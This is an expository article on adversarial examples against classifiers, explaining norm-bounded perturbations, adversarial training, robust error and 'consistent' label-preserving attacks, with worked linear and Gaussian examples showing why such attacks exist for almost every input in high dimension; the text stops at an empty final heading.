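# Does adversarial training protect against label-preserving attacks in high dimension?

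## Perturbations, norms and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the usual illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted each colour value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (University of Idaho, *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2024). The two pictures look the same to a person, and both show a panda.

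The standard defence is adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst small change of each training input within a radius chosen in advance. Attacks like the one on the panda, which change the model's answer but not the true label, are called "consistent". Can adversarial training remove them when inputs have thousands of coordinates or more?

### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the input dimension, d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is 150,528. An input x is a point in d-dimensional space, and a perturbation δ is a second list of d numbers that the attacker adds to x.

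The simplest classifier is linear. It has one weight per coordinate, w = (w₁, …, w_d), and scores an input x by the weighted sum of its coordinates, ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. It outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if the score is negative. The points with score zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface through the origin that divides the space in two. (Some versions add a constant to the score, which moves the boundary off the origin.) The margin of an input is the absolute value of its score, |⟨w, x⟩|, and an attacker must change the score by at least that much to change the output.

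Neural networks have curved boundaries, and nobody has such a simple formula for them. Linear classifiers still matter here because mathematicians can solve them exactly, and because Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable due to their almost linear behavior around a typical input. Their evidence was that an attack derived from the linear approximation reliably fools networks and takes little computation.

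### How far a bounded perturbation moves a score

A norm measures how small a perturbation is. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation, ‖δ‖₂, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value among its coordinates. The perturbations whose norm is at most ε form a ball of radius ε. This ball is round for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ∞, since each coordinate can change by up to ε regardless of the others.

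The corners of the cube lie at Euclidean distance ε√d from its centre, so for a fixed ε they get farther away as the dimension d grows. For the 224-pixel image, with values between 0 and 1 and the common radius ε = 4/255, no single value changes by more than 1.6% of the range, but each corner is about 6.1 from the centre.

To see how much a perturbation from such a ball can change a linear score, let w = (2, −1, 2) and x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The score is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the classifier predicts +1 with a margin of 0.6.

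Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker does best by shifting every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score, so δ = (−ε, +ε, −ε). The score falls by 2ε + ε + 2ε = 5ε. The point reaches the boundary at a radius of 0.12, and any larger radius flips the answer. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker does best by moving the point straight toward the boundary, along −w. The score then falls by 3ε, because w has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and the point reaches the boundary at a radius of 0.2.

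The 5 and the 3 are both norms of w. The first is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the weights; the second is the ℓ2 norm. Each is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker, meaning the norm that measures how far a bounded perturbation can move a linear score. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the general rule. If the attacker works under an ℓp limit, the largest possible shift is

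max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of ⟨w, δ⟩ = ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The proof combines Hölder's inequality, ⟨w, δ⟩ ≤ ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p, with the fact that some δ of any given norm attains equality. The rule gives q = 2 for p = 2, so ℓ2 is its own dual, and q = 1 for p = ∞. The ℓp distance from x to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of w, or |⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖_q. In the example, this is 0.6/5 = 0.12 in ℓ∞ and 0.6/3 = 0.2 in ℓ2, the same radii as before.

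Dimension matters through the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if the weights have average size m, an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε can move the score by εmd, which grows in proportion to d even though the limit on each coordinate is fixed. If each coordinate instead moves by ε in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only εm√d for weights of equal size. For the 224-pixel image, the chosen perturbation therefore moves a linear score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size.

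A norm ball only approximates the set of changes that a person would not notice. Mądry and Kolter's conference tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, also lists small rotations and shifts of the image among the changes one might allow. These change many pixel values a lot, so they fall outside any small ball. The theory still uses norms because they make the worst case computable.

### Clean error and robust error

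A model's clean error is the share of unperturbed inputs x for which its answer differs from the label y. Its robust error at radius ε is the share of inputs for which at least one perturbation in the ball of radius ε makes its answer differ from y. The ball includes the zero perturbation, so robust error is never below clean error. The gap between the two is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

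The definition uses the original input's label, y, even if y is no longer correct for x + δ. If a perturbation turned the panda into a genuine gibbon and the model answered "gibbon", that answer would still add to the robust error.

For a linear model, one can compute robust error exactly because the dual norm gives the worst case. For a network, researchers estimate it by running an attack and counting its successes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) is typical of current practice. For each ImageNet classifier in its main set, it reports accuracy on 1,000 validation images when they are unaltered, after 100 steps of a gradient attack, and under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. Both attacks use an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. A failed attack does not prove that no successful perturbation exists, so measured robust error is a lower bound on the true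 figure. The alternative is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the given radius changes the model's answer. Certificates are rigorous, but Zhao notes that they are often conservative, meaning that the radius they can prove may be well below the radius at which the model fails.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training picks the weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in the form that most later work uses:

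min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ R of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the set of all the model's weights, L is the loss, E is the average over labelled inputs, and R is the radius of the ball. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation finds weights for which even successful attacks do little harm. In practice the average is over a finite training set, and the method is then also called robust empirical risk minimisation.

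For a linear model the inner maximum has an exact solution through the dual norm. A network offers no such shortcut, and the usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). With an ℓ∞ ball, one round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point inside its own ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Move each value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
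3. If any value has strayed more than R from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the perturbed images and with the original labels, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

The next batch starts from scratch, because new weights have new weak spots. Every weight update now costs several extra gradient computations.

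An older shortcut takes a single step of size R. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method and used it for early adversarial training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Without adversarial training, a network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits at a radius of 0.25. After training on an even mix of clean and perturbed digits, the error rate fell to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise instead, which made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for the other. So the gain came from picking the worst direction, as expected from the comparison of shifts above. But the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and a stronger attack could have found more mistakes.

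To test whether PGD comes close to the true inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. This is decent evidence for their conjecture, but it comes from two small datasets.

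If the worst-case loss really is small, no attack inside the ball can succeed on the inputs included in the average. The objective has no term for perturbations outside the ball.

### Two radii

The defender and the attacker each choose a radius. The training radius R is the largest perturbation allowed during adversarial training, and R = 0 is ordinary training. The attack radius ε is the largest perturbation allowed at test time, and it appears in the robust error. Much of the experimental literature uses a single ε for both. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, keep the two separate. They also allow different norms for training and attack, which makes it possible to study how a model trained against ℓ2 perturbations performs against ℓ∞ ones. An attacker can use perturbations larger than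 R, and even when the attacker stops at R, R = ε is not obviously the defender's best choice.

### The scale of inputs and margins

Whether a radius of 0.05 is large depends on the length of the inputs and their typical distance from the boundary. Vilucchio and colleagues fix both by drawing the coordinates of each input independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. Each coordinate then has a typical size of 1/√d, and the squares of all d coordinates add up to about 1, so the input has length about 1.

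The length of such a vector also hardly varies. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) quotes the standard bound that the length differs from its mean by more than t/√d with probability at most 2e^(−t²/2). At d = 10,000, with t = 3, at least about 98% of inputs have a length within 0.03 of the mean.

The distance to a linear boundary, by contrast, depends only on the input's component along w, which is again a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√d. A typical input thus has length 1 but lies only about 1/√d from the boundary. At d = 10,000, that distance is 0.01, and half of all inputs lie closer than 0.0067. The distances are small because the input's length is spread evenly over d directions and the classifier uses only one. They don't depend on the choice of w, since every flat boundary through the origin has the same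 distribution of distances.

With the attack radius fixed at 0.05 in the ℓ2 norm, the attacker can reach the boundary from more inputs as the dimension d grows. At d = 100, the typical distance to the boundary is 0.1, and the attacker can reach it from 38% of inputs. At d = 10,000, the radius is five standard deviations, and fewer than one input in a million is out of reach. A fixed radius is therefore no use for comparing classifiers in this limit, because an unrestricted attacker beats them all.

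The informative radii shrink as d grows. They are of order 1/√d for an ℓ2 attack and 1/d for an ℓ∞ attack, since the shift in the score from an ℓ∞ attack adds up over all d coordinates. An ℓ∞ perturbation of this order is small even relative to a single coordinate. At d = 10,000, a coordinate has a typical size of 0.01, and the perturbation changes it by about 0.0001, or 1%. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore state their results in terms of rescaled attack and training radii, multiplying both by √d for ℓ2 and by d for ℓ∞. They also give the weight vector of the true rule a length of √d, which makes its scores of order 1 in any dimension.

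In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so an image varies much more along some directions than along others, and a classifier that relies on those directions can have larger margins than the formula suggests. The 1/√d scale does extend from linear rules to at least some networks. Daniely and Mehalel prove that in convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, a single gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d flips the answer with probability at least 0.95, provided that the input's coordinates are of comparable size, the depth is constant and the activation function is smooth. Their networks have random weights, as at the start of training, so the theorem does not cover trained networks, whether or not the training was adversarial.

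## What makes an attack consistent

Robust error is measured against the original label, so it counts "gibbon" as a mistake even when the attacker has produced a genuine gibbon. Vilucchio and colleagues separate such cases from real faults in the model by using a definition that refers to both the true rule and the model.

### The definition

The true rule, or target, has two parts. A score function g⋆ gives each input x a real number, and a link function φ⋆ turns that number into the probability that the label y is +1. For a linear target with weights w⋆, the score is ⟨w⋆, x⟩. If the link jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, the label is the sign of the score, and the target is noiseless. If the link rises gradually, as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) does, an input near the boundary can get either label.

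Write ŷ(x) for the model's answer. A perturbation δ within the attack radius ε is a consistent attack on x if

- the model's answer changes: ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x), and
- the target's score does not: g⋆(x + δ) = g⋆(x).

An attack is consistent if it changes the model's answer without changing the target's score. For a linear target, the score is unchanged when ⟨w⋆, δ⟩ = 0, so the attacker can move the input only parallel to the true boundary. This still leaves the attacker d − 1 of the d dimensions to work in.

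The first condition does not depend on the true label, so a perturbation that corrects a wrong answer is also a consistent attack. An attack can be inconsistent without changing the true label, because any change in the target's score makes it inconsistent, even one that moves the input deeper into its own class.

### Three errors

Let 1{…} equal 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The robust error from the previous section is then

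E_rob = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y} ].

The consistent robust error, E_cns, has the same formula, but the maximum runs only over perturbations with g⋆(x + δ) = g⋆(x). The consistent boundary error, E_bnd, keeps that restriction and also requires the model to be right at the start:

E_bnd = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with g⋆(x + δ) = g⋆(x) of 1{ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y and ŷ(x) = y} ].

The boundary, consistent robust and robust errors always satisfy 0 ≤ E_bnd ≤ E_cns ≤ E_rob. For any labelled input, the boundary error and the consistent robust error are maxima over the same set of perturbations, but the boundary error has a stricter condition, so its maximum cannot be larger. The robust error has the same condition as the consistent robust error but is taken over a larger set, so its maximum cannot be smaller. Averaging over inputs preserves both inequalities.

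The zero perturbation does not change the score, so every input that the model gets wrong without an attack counts toward E_cns. E_cns therefore equals the clean error plus E_bnd.

A population of ten inputs in two dimensions shows the differences. Suppose the target's score is x₁ with a noiseless link, so the true label is the sign of x₁. The model's score is 4x₁ + 3x₂, and the attacker has an ℓ2 radius of 1. An unrestricted attacker can shift the model's score by up to 5, the length of the model's weight vector. A consistent attacker must leave x₁ unchanged, so it can shift the score by at most 3.

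| Input | (x₁, x₂) | True label | Model's score | In E_bnd | In E_cns | In E_rob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −1.0) | +1 | −1.0 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | (−0.3, 2.2) | −1 | 5.4 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | (0.6, −0.2) | +1 | 1.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | (−0.9, 0.5) | −1 | −2.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | (0.1, 0.7) | +1 | 2.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | (1.0, 0.1) | +1 | 4.3 | no | no | yes |
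| 7 | (0.2, 1.2) | +1 | 4.4 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | (−0.7, −1.4) | −1 | −7.0 | no | no | no |
| 9 | (1.5, 0.5) | +1 | 7.5 | no | no | no |
| 10 | (−2.0, 0.4) | −1 | −6.8 | no | no | no |

The model gets inputs 1 and 2 wrong without any attack, so the clean error is 0.2. Inputs 3, 4 and 5 have margins below 3, so a consistent attack can flip them, which gives E_bnd = 0.3 and E_cns = 0.5. Inputs 6 and 7 have margins between 3 and 5, so only an attacker who can change x₁ can flip them. Including them brings E_rob to 0.7.

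A fourth number, the share of inputs that admit a consistent attack, is 0.4. Input 1 admits one, but the attack corrects the model's answer by raising x₂ by 1, which lifts the score from −1 to 2. On input 2 the model is wrong by too wide a margin for any consistent perturbation to change its answer, so this input adds to the consistent robust error even though it admits no consistent attack.

### Keeping the score and keeping the label

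With a noiseless target, a perturbation that keeps the target's score also keeps the label, but a perturbation can keep the label while changing the score, as input 6 shows. The strongest attack moves this input from (1.0, 0.1) to (0.2, −0.5), where the model's score is −0.7 and it predicts −1. The true label remains +1 because x₁ is still positive. The attack is inconsistent by the 2026 definition because the target's score drops from 1.0 to 0.2, although most people would call it label-preserving.

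An attacker who keeps x₁ positive cannot bring the model's score on input 7 below 0.66, so no such attack causes an error. The unrestricted attack moves the input to (−0.6, 0.6), where the model's answer and the true label are both −1, but the robust error counts this correct answer as a failure.

The label-preserving robust error is the error when the attacker may use any perturbation in the ball that keeps the true label. The perturbations that keep the score are a subset of those that keep the label, which are a subset of the whole ball. Vilucchio and colleagues note that E_cns is therefore a lower bound on the label-preserving error and E_rob is an upper bound. In the population of ten, E_cns is 0.5, the label-preserving error is 0.6 and E_rob is 0.7.

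The bounds can be much farther apart than that when the model is good. For the Gaussian inputs of the previous section, with a rescaled ℓ2 radius of 1, only two coordinates matter, the target's score and one direction perpendicular to it, and both are standard normal. If the target has weights (1, 0) and the model has weights (1, 0.01), the two are almost perfectly aligned and the clean error is 0.3%. A consistent attacker can shift the model's score by only 0.01, so E_cns is about 0.9%. The robust error is about 68%, the share of inputs within reach of the boundary. The label-preserving error is about 54%, far closer to the upper bound.

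Label-preserving attacks succeed because there is a wedge between the target's boundary and the model's, where the true label is +1 but the model predicts −1. (There is a matching wedge for the other label.) An attacker who has to preserve the label can push an input toward the target's boundary and stop just short of it, inside the wedge. The wedge is narrow, but more than half of all inputs are close enough to be pushed into it. If the model's weights match the target's exactly, the wedge disappears and the label-preserving error drops from 54% to zero.

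So a low consistent robust error does not rule out label-preserving attacks. Whether missing those extra attacks is a serious fault is a matter of judgement. Each one takes an input that clearly belongs to its class and makes it barely belong, as if someone altered a panda until it was only just a panda. Requiring an equal score excludes such cases, and for linear models it reduces the restriction to a single equation. However, it also excludes perturbations that change the score by a negligible amount. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are conservative, and they suggest letting the score change within a small tolerance as a natural generalisation.

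### Other definitions of consistency

The word "consistent" had related meanings before 2026. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) defines a perturbation as consistent if it leaves the probability of every possible label unchanged. This is stricter than preserving only the most probable label, called the Bayes-optimal label. If a perturbation lowers the probability that an input is a panda from 90% to 60%, the Bayes-optimal label is still "panda", but the perturbation is not consistent in this sense.

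With a logistic link, their condition that the probabilities stay the same is equivalent to keeping the score, because different scores give different probabilities. With a step link, all positive scores give the label +1 with certainty, so the condition only requires the label to stay the same. Their set of allowed changes can include horizontal flips, changes of brightness and, for text, replacing words with synonyms, so it need not be a small ball.

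*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) describes consistent perturbations as those that leave the true label unchanged, but its formula allows only perturbations perpendicular to the true weights. Vilucchio and colleagues use the same set for linear targets. Donhauser and colleagues present this restriction as one way to enforce consistency, and input 6 shows why it is not the only way.

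Other researchers require only that the label stay the same. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) takes the true label from a base classifier, which for pictures is human vision, and excludes perturbations that change that label. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) calls an attacker under this restriction a constrained adversary.

### Definitions without a consistency condition

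Much of the literature places no such restriction on the attacker. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare with the model's answer on the perturbed input:

- Prediction change compares it with the model's answer on the original input.
- Corrupted instance compares it with the true label of the original input. This gives the standard robust error.
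- Error region compares it with the true label of the perturbed input.

In the population of ten, the share of vulnerable inputs is 0.6 under prediction change, 0.7 under corrupted instance and 0.8 under error region. Input 2 accounts for the increase from 0.6 to 0.7, because the model misclassifies it and no attack of radius 1 can change the prediction. Input 8 accounts for the increase from 0.7 to 0.8, because moving it to (0.1, −1.4) changes the true label to +1 while the model still predicts −1.

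Each of the three definitions gives odd results in some cases. Under prediction change, a classifier that returns the same answer for every input is perfectly robust. Balcan and colleagues make this point about certified robustness, which guarantees that the answer does not change but not that it is right. A model identical to the target still has inputs near its boundary that an attacker can push across, so it may look very fragile under prediction change and corrupted instance. Its error is zero under the error-region definition, which is partly why Diochnos and colleagues prefer that definition.

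But the error-region figure jumps as soon as the model is slightly wrong. It is about 68% for the nearly perfect Gaussian model with weights (1, 0.01), because an attacker who can reach the true boundary can move into a wedge of misclassified inputs on one side or the other. The consistent robust error instead shrinks smoothly to zero as the model approaches a noiseless target, so it better measures how much a model has learned, though not how many inputs an attacker can exploit.

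Diochnos and colleagues also give an example in which the model looks robust under prediction change but fragile under error region. Inputs are random strings of bits, and a rule outputs "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the target's list has 3 bits and the model's has 100. A random string has about 50 zeros among the model's bits, so changing the model's output takes about 50 flips on average. But an attacker never needs more than four flips to reach a string that the model gets wrong. Setting the target's three bits to 1 makes the correct output "yes", and the model almost always still outputs "no". If the model also outputs "yes", the attacker can make it wrong by flipping one bit that is on the model's list but not the target's.

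Researchers often treat the definitions as interchangeable. Balcan and colleagues show that the constrained-adversary, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent if no allowed perturbation changes the true label. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue that prediction change, corrupted instance and error region nearly agree for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. Treating them as interchangeable is reasonable for photographs at the usual radii, but it fails in the Gaussian linear model at a rescaled radius of 1, where an attacker can change the true label of 68% of inputs. A nearly perfect model can then have an error of 1% or 68%, depending on the definition.

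### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four situations. In the first, the model is wrong before any attack, and no perturbation in the ball changes its answer. In the second and third, the perturbation moves a correctly classified input across the true boundary. In the fourth, labels are noisy, and the model first gives the more likely label, which is also the label drawn. The perturbation then changes the model's answer and lowers the probability of that label from 90% to 60%.

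| What must hold | Wrong from the start | Crosses boundary, model's answer changes | Crosses boundary, model's answer stays | Label probability falls from 90% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score kept (consistent robust error) | counts | does not count | does not count | does not count |
| Label probabilities kept (Raghunathan and colleagues) | counts | does not count | does not count | does not count |
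| Most probable label kept | counts | does not count | does not count | counts |
| Corrupted instance (robust error) | counts | counts | does not count | counts |
| Prediction change | does not count | counts | does not count | counts |
| Error region | counts | does not count | counts | undefined |

Researchers who agree that an attack must preserve the label still disagree about whether it can start from an input the model already misclassifies. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) treats even the zero perturbation of such an input as adversarial. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) excludes these inputs by requiring the model to classify the original correctly. Vilucchio and colleagues report an error for each view. Their consistent robust error includes these inputs, and their consistent boundary error leaves them out.

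Inputs 7 and 8, in the second and third columns of the table, lie close to the true boundary. Neither perturbation is consistent, because each changes the true label. On input 7 the model switches to the new label, which the standard robust error counts as an error. On input 8 it keeps its original answer, which is now wrong, and only the error-region definition counts this as an error. Input 8 is the concern if the goal is for answers to match the true label, while input 7 is the concern if the goal is to recover the label of an original that an attacker has corrupted.

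**Noisy labels.** When an input's label is random, a perturbed input has no single true label to compare with the model's answer. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) state in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that the error-region definition does not apply in this setting. Keeping the score still makes sense, because it preserves the probability of each label even though it doesn't determine which label is drawn.

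Noise does add to the consistent robust error, because that error is measured against the label actually drawn. Suppose the model has exactly the target's weights. A perturbation that keeps the target's score then keeps the model's score too, so no consistent attack exists and the consistent boundary error is zero. The consistent robust error therefore equals the clean error, which here comes entirely from noise. Donhauser and colleagues avoid this in their version by comparing the model's answer with the sign of the true score, even when they flip some of the training labels.

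Imagine that 95 of 100 people see a panda in the original picture and 55 see one after the attack, while the model switches from "panda" to "gibbon". If we treat these shares as label probabilities, the case resembles the fourth column. The attack preserves the most probable label, because a majority still sees a panda, but it changes the probabilities and the score. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the attack counts regardless of what people see in the altered picture.

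Two labels may also be too few to describe what people see. Diochnos and colleagues mention altered images so confusing that someone asked to label them might well answer "I do not know". *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives a third label, 0, to images that belong to neither class, and requires an adversarial example to keep its original class. If we also give the label 0 to images on which people cannot agree, the altered panda loses its original class and so is not an adversarial example.

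### What one can measure

The standard robust error has the practical advantage of requiring only the labels of the original inputs, which every test set contains. The error-region definition requires labels for the perturbed inputs, which are usually missing. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes this problem and adopts the corrupted-instance definition. Balcan and colleagues point out that the constrained-adversary definition has the same problem. Computing the consistent errors requires the target's score as well as its label, and nobody has a formula for a score such as how strongly a picture looks like a panda.

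This limits training as well as measurement. For linear regression, Donhauser and colleagues observe that training only on consistent perturbations would require knowing the direction of the true weights, and that without noise such training would recover those weights. A defender who already knew the direction would not need to learn it from data. Adversarial training therefore uses the whole ball and keeps the original label, even for perturbations that cross the true boundary.

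## Why consistent attacks exist for almost every input

A defender does not know the direction of the true weights, but a theorist can treat it as known and ask whether a consistent attack exists on a given input. For linear classifiers, this question has an exact answer, which depends on how much of the model's weight vector points away from the true one.

### The existence condition

Let the target have weights w⋆ and the model have weights ŵ, and let the attacker be limited to perturbations of ℓp norm at most ε. To change the model's answer, the attacker has to shift the score ⟨ŵ, x⟩ toward zero by at least the margin |⟨ŵ, x⟩|. Only the size of the shift matters, because if a perturbation δ keeps the target's score, so does −δ, which has the same norm and shifts the model's score by the same amount in the opposite direction.

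Now split the model's weights into a part along the target's weights and a part at right angles to them, ŵ = c w⋆ + ŵ⊥. A consistent attack satisfies ⟨w⋆, δ⟩ = 0, so

⟨ŵ, δ⟩ = c⟨w⋆, δ⟩ + ⟨ŵ⊥, δ⟩ = ⟨ŵ⊥, δ⟩.

The part of the model that agrees with the target gives the attacker nothing to work with. The attacker can exploit only ŵ⊥.

To find the largest possible shift, note that subtracting any multiple μ of w⋆ from ŵ leaves ⟨ŵ, δ⟩ unchanged, for the same reason. Hölder's inequality then gives

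|⟨ŵ, δ⟩| = |⟨ŵ − μw⋆, δ⟩| ≤ ε‖ŵ − μw⋆‖_q.

This holds for every μ, so the tightest bound comes from the multiple of w⋆ that lies closest to ŵ. Let D be the smallest value of ‖ŵ − μw⋆‖_q, which is the dual-norm distance from ŵ to the line through w⋆. A standard duality result in convex analysis guarantees that some allowed perturbation attains the bound εD. This gives the condition that Vilucchio and colleagues prove. A consistent attack on x exists exactly when

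εD ≥ |⟨ŵ, x⟩|.

If equality holds, the perturbed input lands on the boundary, a case one can ignore for continuous data. The condition requires no assumptions about the input distribution. Without the consistency requirement, the same argument holds with ‖ŵ‖_q in place of D.

The model with weights (2, −1, 2) gave the input (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) a score of 0.6. Suppose the target's weights are (1, 1, 1), which give the input the same score. The part of ŵ along the target is (1, 1, 1), which leaves ŵ⊥ = (1, −2, 1), with length √6 ≈ 2.45. A consistent ℓ2 attacker therefore needs a radius of 0.6/2.45 ≈ 0.245, compared with 0.2 for an unrestricted attacker.

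Under an ℓ∞ limit, the relevant distance is an ℓ1 distance, and the best multiple is μ = 2. Subtracting it leaves (0, −3, 0), so D = 3. The attack δ = (−ε/2, +ε, −ε/2) achieves this. Its coordinates sum to zero, so the target's score stays the same, while the model's score falls by 3ε. The attacker needs a radius of 0.2, but would need only 0.12 if the target's score could change. The ℓ1 norm of ŵ⊥ is 4, so using it instead of D would overstate the possible drop in the model's score by a third.

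This complication does not arise for ℓ2 attacks, where D is the length of ŵ⊥. That length equals ‖ŵ‖₂ sin θ, where θ is the angle between the model's weights and the target's, and the alignment is cos θ.

### From one input to a share of inputs

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1/d in every coordinate, as before. The model's score is then a normal variable with standard deviation ‖ŵ‖₂/√d, so we can write it as that standard deviation times a standard normal variable Z. The existence condition becomes |Z| ≤ ε√d · D/‖ŵ‖₂. With Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t,

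P(a consistent attack exists) = 2Φ(ε√d · D/‖ŵ‖₂) − 1,

and for ℓ2 attacks this is 2Φ(ε√d · sin θ) − 1.

Without the consistency requirement, sin θ becomes 1. A consistent attacker with radius ε can therefore flip the same inputs as an unrestricted attacker with radius ε sin θ. At an alignment of 0.5, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is 0.87, so the consistency requirement reduces the attacker's effective radius by only 13%.

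The percentages below are calculated from the formula at that alignment. The two larger dimensions match a 28-by-28 MNIST digit and a 224-by-224 colour photograph, but the inputs are still Gaussian.

| Dimension d | ℓ2 radius ε | Inputs with a consistent attack | Inputs with any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 22% | 25% |
| 784 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 784 | 0.01 | 19% | 22% |
| 150,528 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

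A classifier with an alignment of 0.5 performs poorly. For these inputs and a noiseless target, the clean error is θ/π, as in the asymptotic results of Donhauser and colleagues, so the model misclassifies a third of inputs. About a third of the consistent attacks in the second row therefore correct a wrong answer, and the consistent boundary error is about 65%.

A more accurate classifier is safer in lower dimensions, but this advantage nearly disappears when the dimension is high enough. With a clean error of 5%, the angle is 9 degrees, and a consistent attack exists on 34% of inputs at d = 784 and ε = 0.1. At d = 150,528 and the same radius, one exists on all but about one input in a billion.

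### What "almost every" rests on

The attack radius stays fixed as the dimension d grows, while the typical distance to the boundary shrinks like 1/√d. A radius of 0.1 is 2.8 times the typical distance at d = 784 and 39 times at d = 150,528. A consistent attack must also keep the target's score unchanged, which removes one direction of movement and multiplies the attack's reach by sin θ, where θ is the angle between the model's weights and the target's. This factor does not depend on d, so for any fixed θ above zero, the reach still grows like √d relative to the typical distance, and the probability that a consistent attack exists tends to one. The only exception in the limit is perfect alignment, where θ = 0. Vilucchio and colleagues show this for a model whose weights combine the target with random noise, under any ℓp limit with p > 1.

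The angle also has to stay fixed as d grows. If it shrank as fast as 1/√d, the share of exposed inputs would stay below one. Whether the angle shrinks that fast depends on training and the amount of data.

At d = 784 and ε = 0.1, an unrestricted attacker can flip the perfect classifier's answer on 99.5% of inputs. None of these attacks is consistent, because sin θ is zero. Each one moves the input across the true boundary, so the classifier's new answer is correct. The rate is the same for every other linear classifier, including one with random weights, so it doesn't measure how accurate a linear classifier is.

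Robust error depends on θ only through inputs that the model gets wrong by more than the attacker can shift. For noiseless targets and Gaussian inputs, Vilucchio and colleagues prove that the consistent robust error is at least D/‖ŵ‖_q times the robust error at the same radius. For ℓ2, that factor is sin θ. The proof relies on Gaussian margins being most common near zero. If the data left a gap around the model's boundary, every input could lie too far from it for a consistent attacker but close enough for an unrestricted one. The robust error would then be one, and the consistent robust error could be zero.

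### How close the model must come to the target

Suppose a defender will accept consistent attacks on at most 5% of inputs. A standard normal variable falls within 0.063 of zero 5% of the time, so the defender needs ε√d · sin θ ≤ 0.063. At d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the angle θ can be at most about 1.3 degrees, so the alignment must be at least 0.9997 and the clean error at most about 0.7%. At d = 150,528 and the same ε, the largest acceptable angle is 0.09 degrees, and the model can misclassify only about one input in 2,000.

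While the exposed share is small, it is roughly 2.5 · ε√d times the clean error. Each misclassified input thus goes with about 7 exposed inputs at d = 784, and with about 97 at d = 150,528. (Concentration of measure gives a related result for classifiers in general: in high dimension, almost all points lie close to any set that is not very small, including the set of errors.)

The 1.3-degree angle protects only against attacks that keep the target's score. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that an attack that only has to keep the label exists whenever the model's boundary is closer to the input than the true boundary is. The attacker can then move the input straight across the model's boundary without changing the true label. With equal variances, swapping the two boundaries leaves the distribution of distances unchanged, so this holds for half of all inputs at any nonzero angle.

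An attacker who can also move inputs sideways does better. When the boundaries are 1.3 degrees apart, with d = 784 and ε = 0.1, this attacker can move nearly every input into the wedge between them, and the label-preserving error is about 99%. At that radius, no useful angle above zero would protect a linear classifier from these attacks.

### Sparse weights and other norms

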